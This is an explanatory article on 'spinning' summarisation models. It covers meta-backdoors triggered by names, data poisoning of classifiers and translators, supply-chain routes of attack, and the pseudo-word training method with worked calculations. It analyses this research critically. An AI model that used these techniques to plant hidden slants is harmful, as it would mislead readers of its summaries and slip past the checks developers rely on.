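# How summarisation models can be trained or poisoned to slant their summaries, and how this is detected and undone

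## What is a slanted summariser, and how can its summaries still count as correct?

A summarisation model is a computer program that reads a long text and writes a short one. Its makers train it on thousands of articles, each with a summary that a person wrote, and afterwards it can summarise articles that were not in the pile. A slanted summariser is a model of this kind with a lean built in: somebody has interfered with its training so that its summaries favour a chosen tone or opinion, often only when the article mentions a particular name. In public relations the word for this is spin, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2022), in *Spinning Language Models*, took the word over for models. (They write "spinned model"; "spun model" means the same.)

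One of their test articles is a BBC report about a lion that escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa. The report also mentioned that a lion at a game park near Johannesburg had killed an American tourist the week before. A model with a positive slant produced the summary "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa." A model with a negative slant opened with nearly the same words, then added that the escape came "a week after a woman was mauled by a lion".

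Neither sentence contains a factual error. "Badass" is a matter of opinion, and the mauling did happen, though at another park and with another lion. A careful editor might object to the taste and emphasis of both sentences, but an accuracy check would find very little wrong with them.

### One article, many summaries

The task itself leaves room for slant, because people disagree about what a summary should include. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to summarise 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged about 16.6 sentences. In the average article, 5.4 sentences got a vote from at least one of five annotators, but only 0.63 of a sentence got three or more votes, and 0.03 got all five. One article was about thirteen illuminated letters from the old Yankee Stadium that failed to sell at Sotheby's.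 One person's summary mentioned the other baseball memorabilia in the sale, while another's included the owner's wish to pass the letters on to somebody younger. When annotators were told in advance which three questions a summary should answer, agreement rose, but only to 1.4 sentences with three or more votes.

The people who summarised Norwegian news for *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025) reported that highly subjective articles (portrait interviews, reviews, opinion columns) required them to make more choices and raised the risk of misrepresenting the article. Slant is presumably also hardest to prove in summaries of these articles.

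### How a model picks its words

Summarisers, like translation systems, are sequence-to-sequence models, which take in one text and produce another. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. BART, the summariser in most of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, has a list of 50,265 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a row of several hundred numbers that represents it inside the model, and tokens with similar uses end up with similar embeddings.

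From the embeddings of the article, and of whatever part of the summary it has already written, the model computes one number for every token on the list. This number is the token's logit. A higher logit makes the token a likelier next word, and a formula with the name softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model summarising a flood report has written "Residents were" and has three possible next tokens: "evacuated" with a logit of 2, "rescued" with 1 and "stranded" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to the logit of "rescued" changes these to 47%, 47% and 6%. If the article supports all three words, any of them would still be correct, but "rescued" is now about twice as likely to appear. A slant can consist entirely of many small shifts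 like this one.

The logits depend on the model's weights, the millions of internal numbers that training adjusts. Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of ordinary text, for instance by filling in blanked-out words. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of worked examples for one job, here articles with their summaries, and each step adjusts the weights to make the words of the human summary slightly more probable. One common set, XSum, pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries and has 204,045 articles for training. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists it, together with a set from CNN and the Daily Mail, among the most common for evaluating summaries.

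Pre-training is so expensive that many users download a pre-trained model and only fine-tune it themselves. Others download a finished summariser. Both practices are relevant to the attacks.

### What the usual score measures

An article can have many good summaries, so a developer needs a way to grade the one the model wrote. For two decades the standard method has been ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases a machine's summary shares with summaries by people. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004). ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

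The lion makes a convenient worked example, because the sentences are short enough to count by hand. The human summary in XSum begins "Game rangers are searching for a lion which escaped from a wildlife park" and then gives the place, "in South Africa's Western Cape province". That makes 20 words, if the possessive "s" counts as a word of its own, as it does in this scoring. The "badass lion" summary has 13 words and shares eight of them with the human one: a, lion, escaped, from, park, in, South, Africa. Its precision (the share of its own words that match) is 8/13 and its recall (the share of the human summary's words that it covers) is 8/20. ROUGE-1, in the form that most papers report, is the harmonic mean of the two:

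$$\frac{2 \times 8}{13 + 20} = 0.485$$

Papers usually multiply this by 100 and write 48.5. The table below shows the same calculation for four summaries of the lion article. Counting by hand gives the same scores that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report.

| Summary of the lion article | Words | Words in common with the human summary | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22 | 10 | 47.6 |
| Positive slant ("badass lion") | 13 | 8 | 48.5 |
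| Negative slant (brings in the mauling) | 22 | 9 | 42.9 |
| Insulting slant ("lazy lion") | 12 | 9 | 56.2 |

The insulting summary gets the highest ROUGE score by a comfortable margin. It is short, and it has "a national park" where the positive summary has "the Karoo National Park", which gives it a second matching "a". The mention of laziness doesn't help its score. The ordinary model's summary wrongly places the Karoo in a "north-eastern province", but ROUGE treats "north" and "eastern" like any other unmatched words and counts "province" as a match.

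In the slides for the talk that introduced ROUGE, Lin (2004) compared two sentences with the reference "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-N, which compares words and phrases, scores "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" equally. ROUGE-L separates them because it depends on word order, but it doesn't guard against a wrong province or price, because the error can sit in the right place in the sentence.

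In tests, ROUGE has been a weak guide to whether a summary is faithful to its article. Kryściński and colleagues had five judges rate each summary from 13 systems and found a correlation of 0.08 between ROUGE-1 and factual consistency, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Comparing rankings instead of raw scores raised the correlation to 0.27. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of about 0.20 between ROUGE-1 and faithfulness to the article, compared with 0.43 for a classifier that estimates whether the article supports the summary. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) still cites this problem as a reason to compare summaries with the source article and not only with a summary written by someone else.

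So when a paper reports that a spun model kept its ROUGE score, we can safely infer that its summaries still use roughly the words a human summary would use. That is evidence that the model stays on topic, but it is poor evidence that the summaries are true and no evidence that they are fair.

### Backdoors with a fixed output

ROUGE also ignores tone, so researchers generally measure it with a sentiment classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text is positive or negative. These classifiers are imprecise. In *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, the first version of their work, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) used one trained on Yelp and film reviews. It rated the news in XSum as about 60% negative before any tampering.

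A sentiment classifier can itself be the victim of an attack, and some of the clearest early backdoors are of this kind. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a name or a topic. One way to plant it is data poisoning: the attacker adds or alters training examples and leaves the victim to train on them. (Poisoning can also work without any trigger and shift the model's behaviour on every input, in which case the term is trigger-free poisoning.)

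In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 examples to the 67,439 used to train a sentiment classifier, to make it label text containing the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. They tested it on 100 negative sentences with the title inserted. When the planted examples contained the title, the classifier labelled all 100 sentences positive. When the planted examples contained none of the title's words, which made them harder to find, it still labelled 49% positive. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%, so a developer monitoring accuracy would not have noticed the attack. The same team also made a German-to-English translation model translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee".

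Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, attacked translation systems less directly. Developers often enlarge a German–English training set by collecting English sentences from the web and having a second system translate them into German. Wang's team planted English sentences with an insult in front of a name, such as "reprobate Albert Einstein". The second system sometimes drops the insult, leaving "Albert Einstein" in the German sentence and "reprobate Albert Einstein" in the English one. A translation system trained on enough of these pairs learns to add the insult. An attack could succeed with poisoned sentences making up 0.02% of the training set. The attack added "madman" to Van Gogh in 92.9% of tests, but "flat" to "earth" in only 40.1%. Both "earth" and "flat" were far more common in the clean data, and Wang and colleagues note that correct translations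 already in the training data make an attack harder. In an earlier paper, *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020), much the same group attached adjectives to the word "Immigrant" and found that flattering ones ("honest", "courageous") worked about as well as hostile ones ("unskilled", "opportunistic").

In each of these attacks, the attacker knows in advance the exact output they want, and that output is wrong. A German reader would reject "hot coffee" as a translation of *Eiskaffee*. A defender with a list of correct answers can detect the attack if the list includes the trigger.

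### The meta-backdoor

A meta-backdoor does away with the fixed wording. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define it by means of a yes-or-no test on the output:

$$t^*_{meta} : \mathcal{Y} \to \{0, 1\}$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all outputs the model could produce, and the attacker wants the test to return 1 whenever the input contains the trigger. The test might be whether a sentiment classifier labels the summary positive, whether a toxicity classifier finds an insult in it, or whether the summary supports some hypothesis, such as "success". This test is the meta-task. The main task is the model's intended job, which for a summariser is writing accurate summaries, and a spun model has to do both. Meta-task accuracy is the percentage of the model's outputs that the classifier labels the way the attacker wants.

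Older backdoors are a trivial case of this definition, in which the test is whether the output equals a certain label or contains a certain phrase. Checking for a property like "positive" requires another model, because a simple comparison is not enough. The attacker also cannot write the output in advance, because a positive summary of a merger shares few words with a positive summary of a football match.

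Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov present their attack as the first to exploit the fact that one input can have several plausible outputs. That is nearly right, but Wallace and colleagues had already poisoned a language model that writes the next comment in an online discussion, so that the words "Apple iPhone" led to negative remarks. They prescribed only the tone of the remarks, so their attack also targeted a property of the output, though they didn't call it that. When the training data contained 150 concealed examples, readers judged nearly 20% of the results negative. But their model had no main task that conflicted with the negative tone, because a model chatting about phones has no source article to be faithful to and so has little to get wrong.

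### When slant and accuracy can go together

Let $A(x)$ be the set of acceptable summaries of an article $x$. A model with a meta-backdoor can do both its main task and the meta-task on $x$ if at least one summary in $A(x)$ passes the attacker's test. The experiment with the five annotators suggests that $A(x)$ is generally large and varied for news, so there is a fair chance that it contains a positive summary, a negative one and one in between. The attacker only has to change which of them the model picks.

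A classifier's output can't be slanted and still correct when the input has only one correct label. For a scathing film review that label is Negative, so $A(x)$ has a single member. An attacker who wants Positive has to make the model wrong, and one who wants Negative changes nothing, because an unattacked model would give that label anyway. The same is true of longer outputs if the task has a single correct answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of part-of-speech tagging, where the model labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, and the output can be arbitrarily long.

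Translation lies somewhere in between. A sentence usually has several good translations, but they differ far less than summaries do, because a translator must not leave things out. Wallace and colleagues suggest that translators were the hardest of their targets because input and output match almost one to one. A slant should therefore reduce a translator's accuracy more than a summariser's, and it did in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's measurements.

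The weak point of the argument is the word "acceptable", which could mean plausible, accurate, or both accurate and fair. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the attacker's aim as a summary that is plausible given the article's topic and content, and they add that for propaganda an output "need not be true or even grammatically correct", since people share links without reading them. Elsewhere in the same paper, they define the main task by saying that "the summary must be accurate". An article has a great many plausible summaries, nearly always including a cheerful one. Fewer are accurate, and fewer still are also fair, so the argument from many valid outputs gets weaker as the standard gets stricter. The evidence that spun models still do their job comes from ROUGE, which measures something close to plausibility.

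### Three awkward articles

Some articles about deaths cannot be summarised both correctly and positively. In the lion report, the tourist's death was background, so a summary that left it out was no worse. But if a report says only that a worker fell to his death at a certain company's plant, no honest summary of it is cheerful. (An obituary is different, because a life can be summarised warmly.) A spun model can report the death and fail the attacker's test, write about the company's proud history and so fail to summarise the article, or make something up. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that some texts are "inherently negative" and have no summary that is both coherent and positive. This is one of their two explanations for the articles on which spinning failed.

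Most bad news comes mixed with other things, so a model can slant a summary by leaving the bad news out. The first version of their study, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, includes a BBC report on floods in central Europe in which at least 13 people had died and two were missing. On the original article, the spun model wrote an ordinary summary about evacuations from the Bavarian town of Deggendorf. With the trigger in the article, it wrote instead that "Firefighters in Germany have rescued four farmers from their homes". The article does describe the rescue of four farmers, but a helicopter picked them up just before the water covered their tractor, and their homes are not mentioned. The summary therefore omits the deaths and also gets the rescue slightly wrong. The slant doesn't depend on that error. A fact-checker comparing the summary with the article would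 pass a corrected version, such as "a helicopter rescued four farmers from the flood at Deggendorf", even though it is cheerful and thoroughly misleading about a flood that killed at least 13 people.

The ordinary summary also left out the deaths. Any summariser has to leave things out, so a single omission can't show whether a slant was intended. To find out, one would have to check whether the omissions across many articles all favour the same side.

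Spun summaries can also be plainly false. Another article in the same set covers the sale of Blackcircles, a Scottish online tyre seller, to Michelin. According to the spun summary, Michelin paid "£1.5bn, with the aim of driving up annual sales by 20%". The text given to the model contains no price. It lists annual sales of £28 million, which would make £1.5 billion more than fifty times sales, and describes growth of about 20% a year as something the firm had already achieved. Such a summary fails the main task on any ordinary understanding of "accurate".

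With XSum, it is hard to attribute the invention to the slant. The dataset's summaries are the introductory sentences of BBC articles, and the model sees only the text that follows. The tyre article refers to "that sale price" without stating it, presumably because the figure was in the missing sentence. A model trained on thousands of such pairs learns to supply details it cannot know. Maynez and colleagues had people check 500 XSum articles against summaries from four models and against the journalists' own. Between 73% and 79% of the models' summaries contained something the article did not support, as did 76.9% of the journalists'. The journalists presumably knew the facts, but even for the best of the four models, over 90% of the unsupported material was erroneous. Without the trigger in the tyre article, the same spun model has the sale going through "for an undisclosed sum", which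 is also a guess, though a more cautious one.

The slant may determine which way the model guesses. In the final version of the study, a positive summary of an election report from West Lothian, in Scotland, describes "a strong sense of optimism about the future" there, "on the banks of the River Clyde". The article never mentions the Clyde, which runs through Glasgow, not West Lothian. That summary scored 37.3 on ROUGE-1, compared with 32.1 for the ordinary model's summary.

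### Why the attacker starts without examples, and why the trigger is a name

The obvious way to make a model write favourable summaries would be to fine-tune it on favourable summaries. For some opinions that works, because the world already contains plenty of text that expresses them. For a product that went on sale last week, or a politician nobody has heard of yet, there is no such text. The attacker would have to take a large and varied lot of articles, put the name in, and write a positive summary of each by hand. Having a machine write them looks like the way out, except that a machine that writes positive summaries on demand is the very thing the attacker is trying to build. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the problem circular, and they get round it by letting a sentiment classifier steer the training directly, so that nobody has to write any slanted summaries at all. (The circle was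 tighter in 2021 than it is now. A present-day chatbot can produce a favourable summary of most articles on request.)

Many laboratory backdoors are triggered by an odd string of characters that the attacker inserts into the input. That is useless for propaganda, because the attacker does not write the news. An attacker who could edit the article before it reached the model could add the spin directly, without a backdoor. The trigger therefore has to be something that other people will write on their own, in articles the attacker has never seen, and the name of a person, company or product is the natural choice. Wallace and colleagues made the same point about the trigger phrase "Apple iPhone". A company that used a poisoned classifier to gauge opinion on Twitter would get the wrong answer from ordinary users' tweets.

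Natural triggers have drawbacks for the attacker. The name can appear in the headline or in the last paragraph, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that its position affects how well the spin works. The definition is also loose, because the meta-task tests the tone of the whole summary rather than the attitude towards the name. In the first version of the study, the trigger "Twitter" replaced a random word in the lion article, and the resulting summary complimented the lion. Tone and attitude usually match, since an article that mentions a company is often about that company. But a cheerful summary of a court case that the company lost could just as well be positive about the other side. To control the attitude towards the name, an attacker would need a stance classifier, a model that judges whether a text is for or against a given thing. The 2021 version mentions stance as a possible meta-task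 but does not try it.

### Routes of attack

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov distinguish between attackers who use a spun model themselves and attackers who get somebody else to use it.

The attacker's simplest option is to run the model themselves. They set up an account that posts news summaries favouring whomever they choose. Social media platforms look for automated accounts, but automation alone does not disqualify an account that posts news or sports summaries. This attacker does not strictly need a hidden backdoor, since no victim inspects the model, but the trigger is still useful because it keeps the account's output normal on every other subject.

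The remaining routes use the supply chain, meaning the datasets, models and services from which a developer assembles a summariser. One is to poison a dataset. This requires the least from the victim, who trains the model on their own machines with their own code but uses some article-and-summary pairs from elsewhere. The poisoned pairs need slanted summaries, so the circularity problem returns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solve it by building a spun model first and using it to generate them.

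Alternatively, the attacker releases a pre-trained model that cannot summarise yet. The victim fine-tunes it on clean summaries, and the attacker hopes the slant survives this training, which they don't control and which may use data they have never seen. The attacker can also release a finished summariser. Some victims will use it as it is, while others will fine-tune it further on their own clean examples, in which case the slant must survive that training too. An attacker can also introduce the slant through training code that victims get from strangers or through training services they rent. The first version of the study concentrated on training code and rented services, and assumed that the attacker fully controls the training.

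All the supply-chain routes are plausible because few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so nearly all of them build on parts made by others. A spun part is also hard to notice because it behaves almost normally on any article that does not contain the trigger name, and a firm that summarises thousands of articles a day may take a long time to look closely at the few that do.

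## How can a classifier's verdict be used to train a summariser?

A sentiment classifier can score a finished summary, but the score alone isn't enough to train the summariser. An attacker who wants more positive summaries also has to know how much a slight increase in each of the model's weights would raise or lower the score. The smaller version of BART, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mostly used, has 140 million weights.

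Ordinary training gets this information from a gradient. The training program computes a loss, a number that goes up as the model does worse. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the slopes, works backwards from the loss through every calculation that led to it, multiplying the slopes of successive calculations together (the chain rule of calculus). The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next few articles. For XSum, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran 200,000 of these steps.

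Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive calculations, so a single slope of zero makes the gradient zero for every calculation before it. One of the calculations between the summariser and the classifier has a slope of zero.

### Where the gradient stops

The summariser produces probabilities and the classifier takes words, so a program has to pick the words. In the flood report example, "evacuated" had a logit of 2, "rescued" 1 and "stranded" 0, so a program that picks the most likely word writes "evacuated". If a small change to the weights raises the logit of "rescued" to 1.1, the program still writes "evacuated" and the classifier returns the same score. The slope of the score with respect to the weights is therefore zero until "rescued" overtakes "evacuated", at which point the score jumps and the slope is undefined. The attacker can't use this slope to work out which weights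 to change.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2021 that picking words with arg max (the operation that returns the position of the largest number) "breaks backpropagation". Beam search, which builds several sentences at once and chooses among them at the end, has the same problem.

Ordinary summarisation training avoids this problem by never having the model pick a word. At each position in a human-written summary, the program looks up the probability the model gave to the human's word and takes the negative logarithm as the loss. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then feeds the model the human's word before moving to the next position, even if the model would have written a different one. This works only with human summaries to compare against, and the attacker has no positive ones.

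### Pseudo-words

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's solution is to leave out the picking and give the classifier the probabilities. They call the arrangement adversarial task stacking, because the classifier sits on top of the summariser during training and the summariser has to do well at both tasks. For an article that contains the trigger, one pass goes like this:

1. The summariser computes a logit for every token at every position in the summary.
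2. Softmax turns the logits at each position into probabilities.
3. A classifier normally starts by looking up each incoming token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per token. Here the program skips the lookup. It takes the average of all the rows, weighting each row by the probability of its token. The result is a pseudo-word.
4. The rest of the classifier processes the pseudo-words as if they were ordinary word embeddings, and returns a probability for the label that the attacker wants, such as "positive".
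5. The negative logarithm of this probability is the meta-task loss.
6. Backpropagation carries the slopes back through the classifier, the embedding matrix and softmax into the summariser. The program updates the summariser's weights and leaves the classifier's alone.

With $\theta$ for the summariser, $\phi$ for the classifier, $\sigma$ for softmax and $W_\phi$ for the classifier's embedding matrix, steps 1 to 4 are

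$$\phi\big(\sigma(\theta(x^*)) \times W_\phi\big)$$

where $x^*$ is the article with the trigger in it. An ordinary word is a special case: if one token has a probability of 1, the multiplication returns exactly that token's row. The difference is that the pseudo-word moves a little whenever a probability moves a little, so the slopes survive.

The classifier has to stay frozen, because otherwise training could lower the meta-task loss by making the classifier label everything positive, which is easier than making the summariser write positive summaries. The attacker no longer needs the classifier when training ends, because the slant is in the summariser's own weights. The finished file looks like any other BART model.

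The averaging behind pseudo-words was several years old when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov presented them as a novel technique, though their use in backdooring may be new. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (2017) describes a system that trains a text generator to produce a chosen attribute by feeding a "soft" generated sentence into a classifier. Its loss, like the attack's, adds the classifier's part to an ordinary text-modelling part. That system had no trigger and no victim. The attack mostly adds the switching, so that the model slants its summary only when the article contains the name.

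### A worked example

Suppose that the summariser is about to describe a company's results and has three candidate adjectives, "poor", "steady" and "strong". To keep the arithmetic small, let the classifier's embeddings be single numbers: −1 for "poor", 0 for "steady" and +1 for "strong". The classifier turns an embedding $e$ into a probability of "positive" with the formula

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4e}}$$

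(the first $e$ on the right is the constant 2.718, the second the embedding). It gives "poor" 2%, "steady" 50% and "strong" 98%.

The logits are 1, 1 and 0, so softmax gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The pseudo-word is the weighted average of the embeddings:

$$\bar e = 0.42 \times (-1) + 0.42 \times 0 + 0.16 \times 1 \approx -0.27$$

(with the unrounded probabilities). The classifier gives this point a 26% chance of being positive. The attacker wants 100%, and the loss is $-\ln 0.26$, or about 1.36. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of word $i$ works out as

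$$-4\,(1 - P)\;p_i\,(e_i - \bar e)$$

where $p_i$ is the word's probability and $e_i$ its embedding. To lower the loss, the program subtracts each slope from its logit, here with a step size of 1.

| Word | Embedding | Logit before | Probability before | Slope of the loss | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | −1 | 1 | 0.42 | +0.92 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| steady | 0 | 1 | 0.42 | −0.34 | 1.34 | 0.57 |
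| strong | +1 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.59 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The new pseudo-word is at +0.11, and one step has raised the classifier's probability of "positive" from 0.26 to just over 0.60. In a real model the program can't set the logits directly, so it carries these three slopes further back and adjusts the weights that produced the logits. This is slower and also affects every other sentence the model writes.

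"Steady" gains even though it is neutral, because the slope depends on how a word's score compares with the current average. That average was −0.27, so any word with a higher score goes up.

The factor $p_i$ in the formula matters more, because it makes a word move in proportion to the probability it already has. Suppose there were a fourth adjective, "delicious", just as positive as "strong" but with a logit of −8 because it doesn't suit company results. Its slope would be about −0.0002, roughly a three-thousandth of the slope for "strong". So the classifier mostly shifts probability among words that were already likely, which is presumably a large part of why spun summaries stay on topic. This doesn't guarantee that they will, because small shifts add up over 200,000 steps. For example, "badass" cannot have been a likely word for a lion in a model trained on BBC introductions.

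### An average is not a word

After that step, the classifier gives the pseudo-word a 60% chance of being positive, but the summariser can't print a pseudo-word. If it prints its most likely word, "steady", the classifier's rating is 50%. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, the classifier's ratings will average 55%.

A positive verdict doesn't guarantee a positive sentence, because the classifier rates the average of the candidate words' embeddings and the most likely word can still be negative. Suppose "grim" has a probability of 40% and an embedding of −1, while "hopeful" and "bright" each have a probability of 30% and an embedding of +1. The average is +0.2, which the classifier rates 69% positive, but the most likely word is "grim".

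Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions instead of one, which adds a second problem. The average of several words' embeddings can land in a region that contains no words, where the classifier has had no training. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) define the distance from the average to the nearest real embedding as the "vocabulary error", and argue that a scoring model's feedback becomes less reliable as this distance grows. The error is larger when the probabilities are spread over many words. In the toy example it falls from 0.27 before the step to 0.11 after.

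Tejaswi and colleagues measured how much harm this does in practice, though on a different kind of generator, a diffusion language model, which starts from a blanked-out text and fills it in over several rounds. They steered it with the gradient of a model that scores chatbot answers. Some runs fed averages to the scoring model, while others fed it real, randomly drawn tokens and used the average only for the backward pass. Real tokens did better when the generator drew its words cautiously, at a temperature of 0.1. On one set of prompts, the best of four answers scored 2.95 with real tokens and 2.19 with averages. At a temperature of 0.7 the order reversed, with 3.62 for real tokens and 3.95 for averages. The order also reversed on the two other sets of prompts. So averages are a usable input for a scoring model, and sometimes work better than real tokens.

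The same experiments also show the effect of optimising too heavily for one model's scores. Tejaswi and colleagues had a second model, which played no part in the steering, rate the answers. Its ratings improved for the first three or four gradient steps per round and then collapsed.

Some evidence suggests that large language models treat an average of several words as a single word. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fed a 32-billion-weight model its own averaged embeddings over nearly a million steps of mathematical reasoning. The model's next prediction was almost the same as if it had received only the most likely token, and often had nothing in common with the prediction from the second most likely. When they mixed two tokens 60 to 40, both left traces in the first two or three layers of the network, after which the 60% token steadily took over. A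 classifier that worked like this would correctly rate the "grim" mixture negative. But the sentiment classifier in the attack is about 250 times smaller and judges sentiment rather than predicting the next word, so I wouldn't rely on the comparison.

The classifier may also not see whole sentences as the finished summariser would write them. In the training formula, the pseudo-words line up position by position with the human summary, which suggests that the summariser is given the human's earlier words at each position, as in ordinary training. The classifier would then receive a series of averages, each computed to follow the human's words. A finished summariser has to continue from its own words, and two choices that each fit after the human's words may not fit together.

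### The four losses

Pushing up the classifier's score is only half of the job, because the victim also has to find the summariser useful and unremarkable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore make two copies of every training article. One is the original article $x$ with its human summary $y$. The other is a copy $x^*$ with the trigger in it, and a summary $\tilde y$ that differs from $y$ only in that it may also contain the trigger. The training program computes two losses on each copy and adds them up:

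$$\ell = a\,L_{main}(x, y) + (1-a)\,L_{meta}(x^*, \text{wanted}) + \frac{1}{c}\Big[a\,L_{main}(x^*, \tilde y) + (1-a)\,L_{meta}(x, \text{opposite})\Big]$$

$L_{main}$ is the ordinary summarisation loss and $L_{meta}$ is the classifier's loss. "Wanted" is the attacker's target label, such as "positive", and "opposite" is its reverse. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between summarising and slanting, and $c$ shrinks the last two terms. The table gives the weights for $a = 0.9$ and $c = 4$, the values used in the experiments on plain text generation.

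| Term | What it rewards | Weight | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{main}(x, y)$ | good summaries of ordinary articles | 0.9 | The model gets worse at its job, and the victim notices |
| $L_{meta}(x^*, \text{wanted})$ | the slant, when the trigger is present | 0.1 | There is no slant |
| $L_{main}(x^*, \tilde y)$ | good summaries when the trigger is present | 0.225 | Positive words replace the summary |
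| $L_{meta}(x, \text{opposite})$ | no slant when the trigger is absent | 0.025 | The slant can leak into every article |

The third term works against the second because the summary $\tilde y$ isn't slanted. Every step pulls the model towards the slant and, more weakly, back towards what the BBC wrote. This weaker pull is essential. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov switched off the last two terms, ROUGE-1 on articles with the trigger fell below 2.

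The fourth term is a blunt instrument. An attacker who wants to leave ordinary summaries alone would ideally ask for the tone they had before the attack. This term asks for the opposite tone, and relies on its small weight and on the first term to prevent ordinary summaries from turning gloomy. It also needs an opposite to exist. The toxicity classifier had no label for "not toxic", so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov dropped the term in those experiments, at a slight cost on articles without the trigger. For the meta-task of supporting a hypothesis, they used "neutral" as the opposite of "entailment". (That classifier compares two texts, so they converted the hypothesis, "success", into embeddings and attached it to the end of the pseudo-words.)

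### Choosing the weight

A fixed $a$ takes trial and error, since the two losses have different scales and the balance changes as training goes on. For summarisation, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let the multiple gradient descent algorithm choose it. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted this algorithm to large neural networks. It computes the gradient of each loss separately and picks the mixture with the smallest overall length. With two losses there is a formula for the answer:

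$$a = \frac{(g_{meta} - g_{main}) \cdot g_{meta}}{\lVert g_{main} - g_{meta} \rVert^2}$$

Here $g_{main}$ and $g_{meta}$ are the two gradients, and the algorithm replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with a main gradient of (2, 0) and a meta gradient of (0, 1). Weighting the gradients equally would give a combined gradient of (1, 0.5), and a small step along it would lower the main loss four times as fast as the meta-task loss. The formula gives $a = 0.2$ and a combined gradient of (0.4, 0.8), which lowers both losses at the same rate. If the gradients are exactly opposed, say (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the combined gradient is zero and the model doesn't change, because any step that helped one task would hurt the other. Sener and Koltun cite a proof that either the formula's combined gradient is zero or a small enough step along it improves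 both tasks.

The algorithm doesn't account for the attacker's priorities. Many compromises between accuracy and slant are possible, and an attacker who cares more about one than the other would still have to set $a$ by hand. The algorithm is most convenient for someone who can't experiment, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention the case of malicious code that runs inside another person's training job.

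### Putting the name into the training data

The 2021 version of the attack made the copies with the trigger by replacing a random word of the article with the trigger name and leaving the summary unchanged. This often produces nonsense. It also teaches the model to leave the name out of its summaries, because the name appears in thousands of training articles but in none of their summaries. This is a serious defect for propaganda, since a glowing summary does little to promote a product it doesn't mention.

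The later version, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call "smart replace", looks for a name that occurs in both the article and the human summary, and replaces it with the trigger throughout. If both texts say that a footballer called Harris scored a goal, and the trigger is "Mercedes", both now say that Mercedes scored it. The altered sentence is false but grammatical, with the trigger where a name belongs. With smart replace, the classifier labelled 65.3% of the summaries positive when the trigger was present, compared with 60.5% for random replacement and 41.2% for an untouched model. ROUGE-1 was slightly lower, at 40.2 instead of 40.5.

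Smart replace doesn't work for translation, because the name may be spelt differently in the two languages, so the translation experiments used random replacement. A more elaborate program could insert the translated name into the text in the other language, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't build one.

### Empty positions

Models train on several articles at once, and the summaries in a batch have different lengths. The program fills out the shorter ones with padding, a special token that marks empty positions. The ordinary summarisation loss skips these positions, so whatever the model puts there doesn't affect the loss.

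The classifier has no such rule. If it also receives the padded positions, the summariser can easily satisfy it by writing an ordinary summary and filling the empty positions with cheerful words. In the XSum experiments a summary could have up to 60 tokens, and the human summary of the lion article has 19 words (20 by ROUGE's count), so the cheerful words could take up more space than the summary. The meta-task loss would fall during training, but the actual summaries would hardly change.

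To prevent this, the program multiplies the probabilities by zero wherever the human summary has padding, and for the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. The classifier then receives a row of zeros at these positions. Nothing the summariser does there can affect the score, so the slope is zero, this time intentionally.

### Two different lists of tokens

Step 3 of the method implicitly requires both models to use the same number for each token, because it multiplies the probability of token number 46,137 by row 46,137 of the classifier's embedding matrix. BART and the RoBERTa classifiers in the summarisation experiments meet this requirement because they share a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Most other pairs of models have different token lists, so the multiplication would pair tokens with the wrong embeddings.

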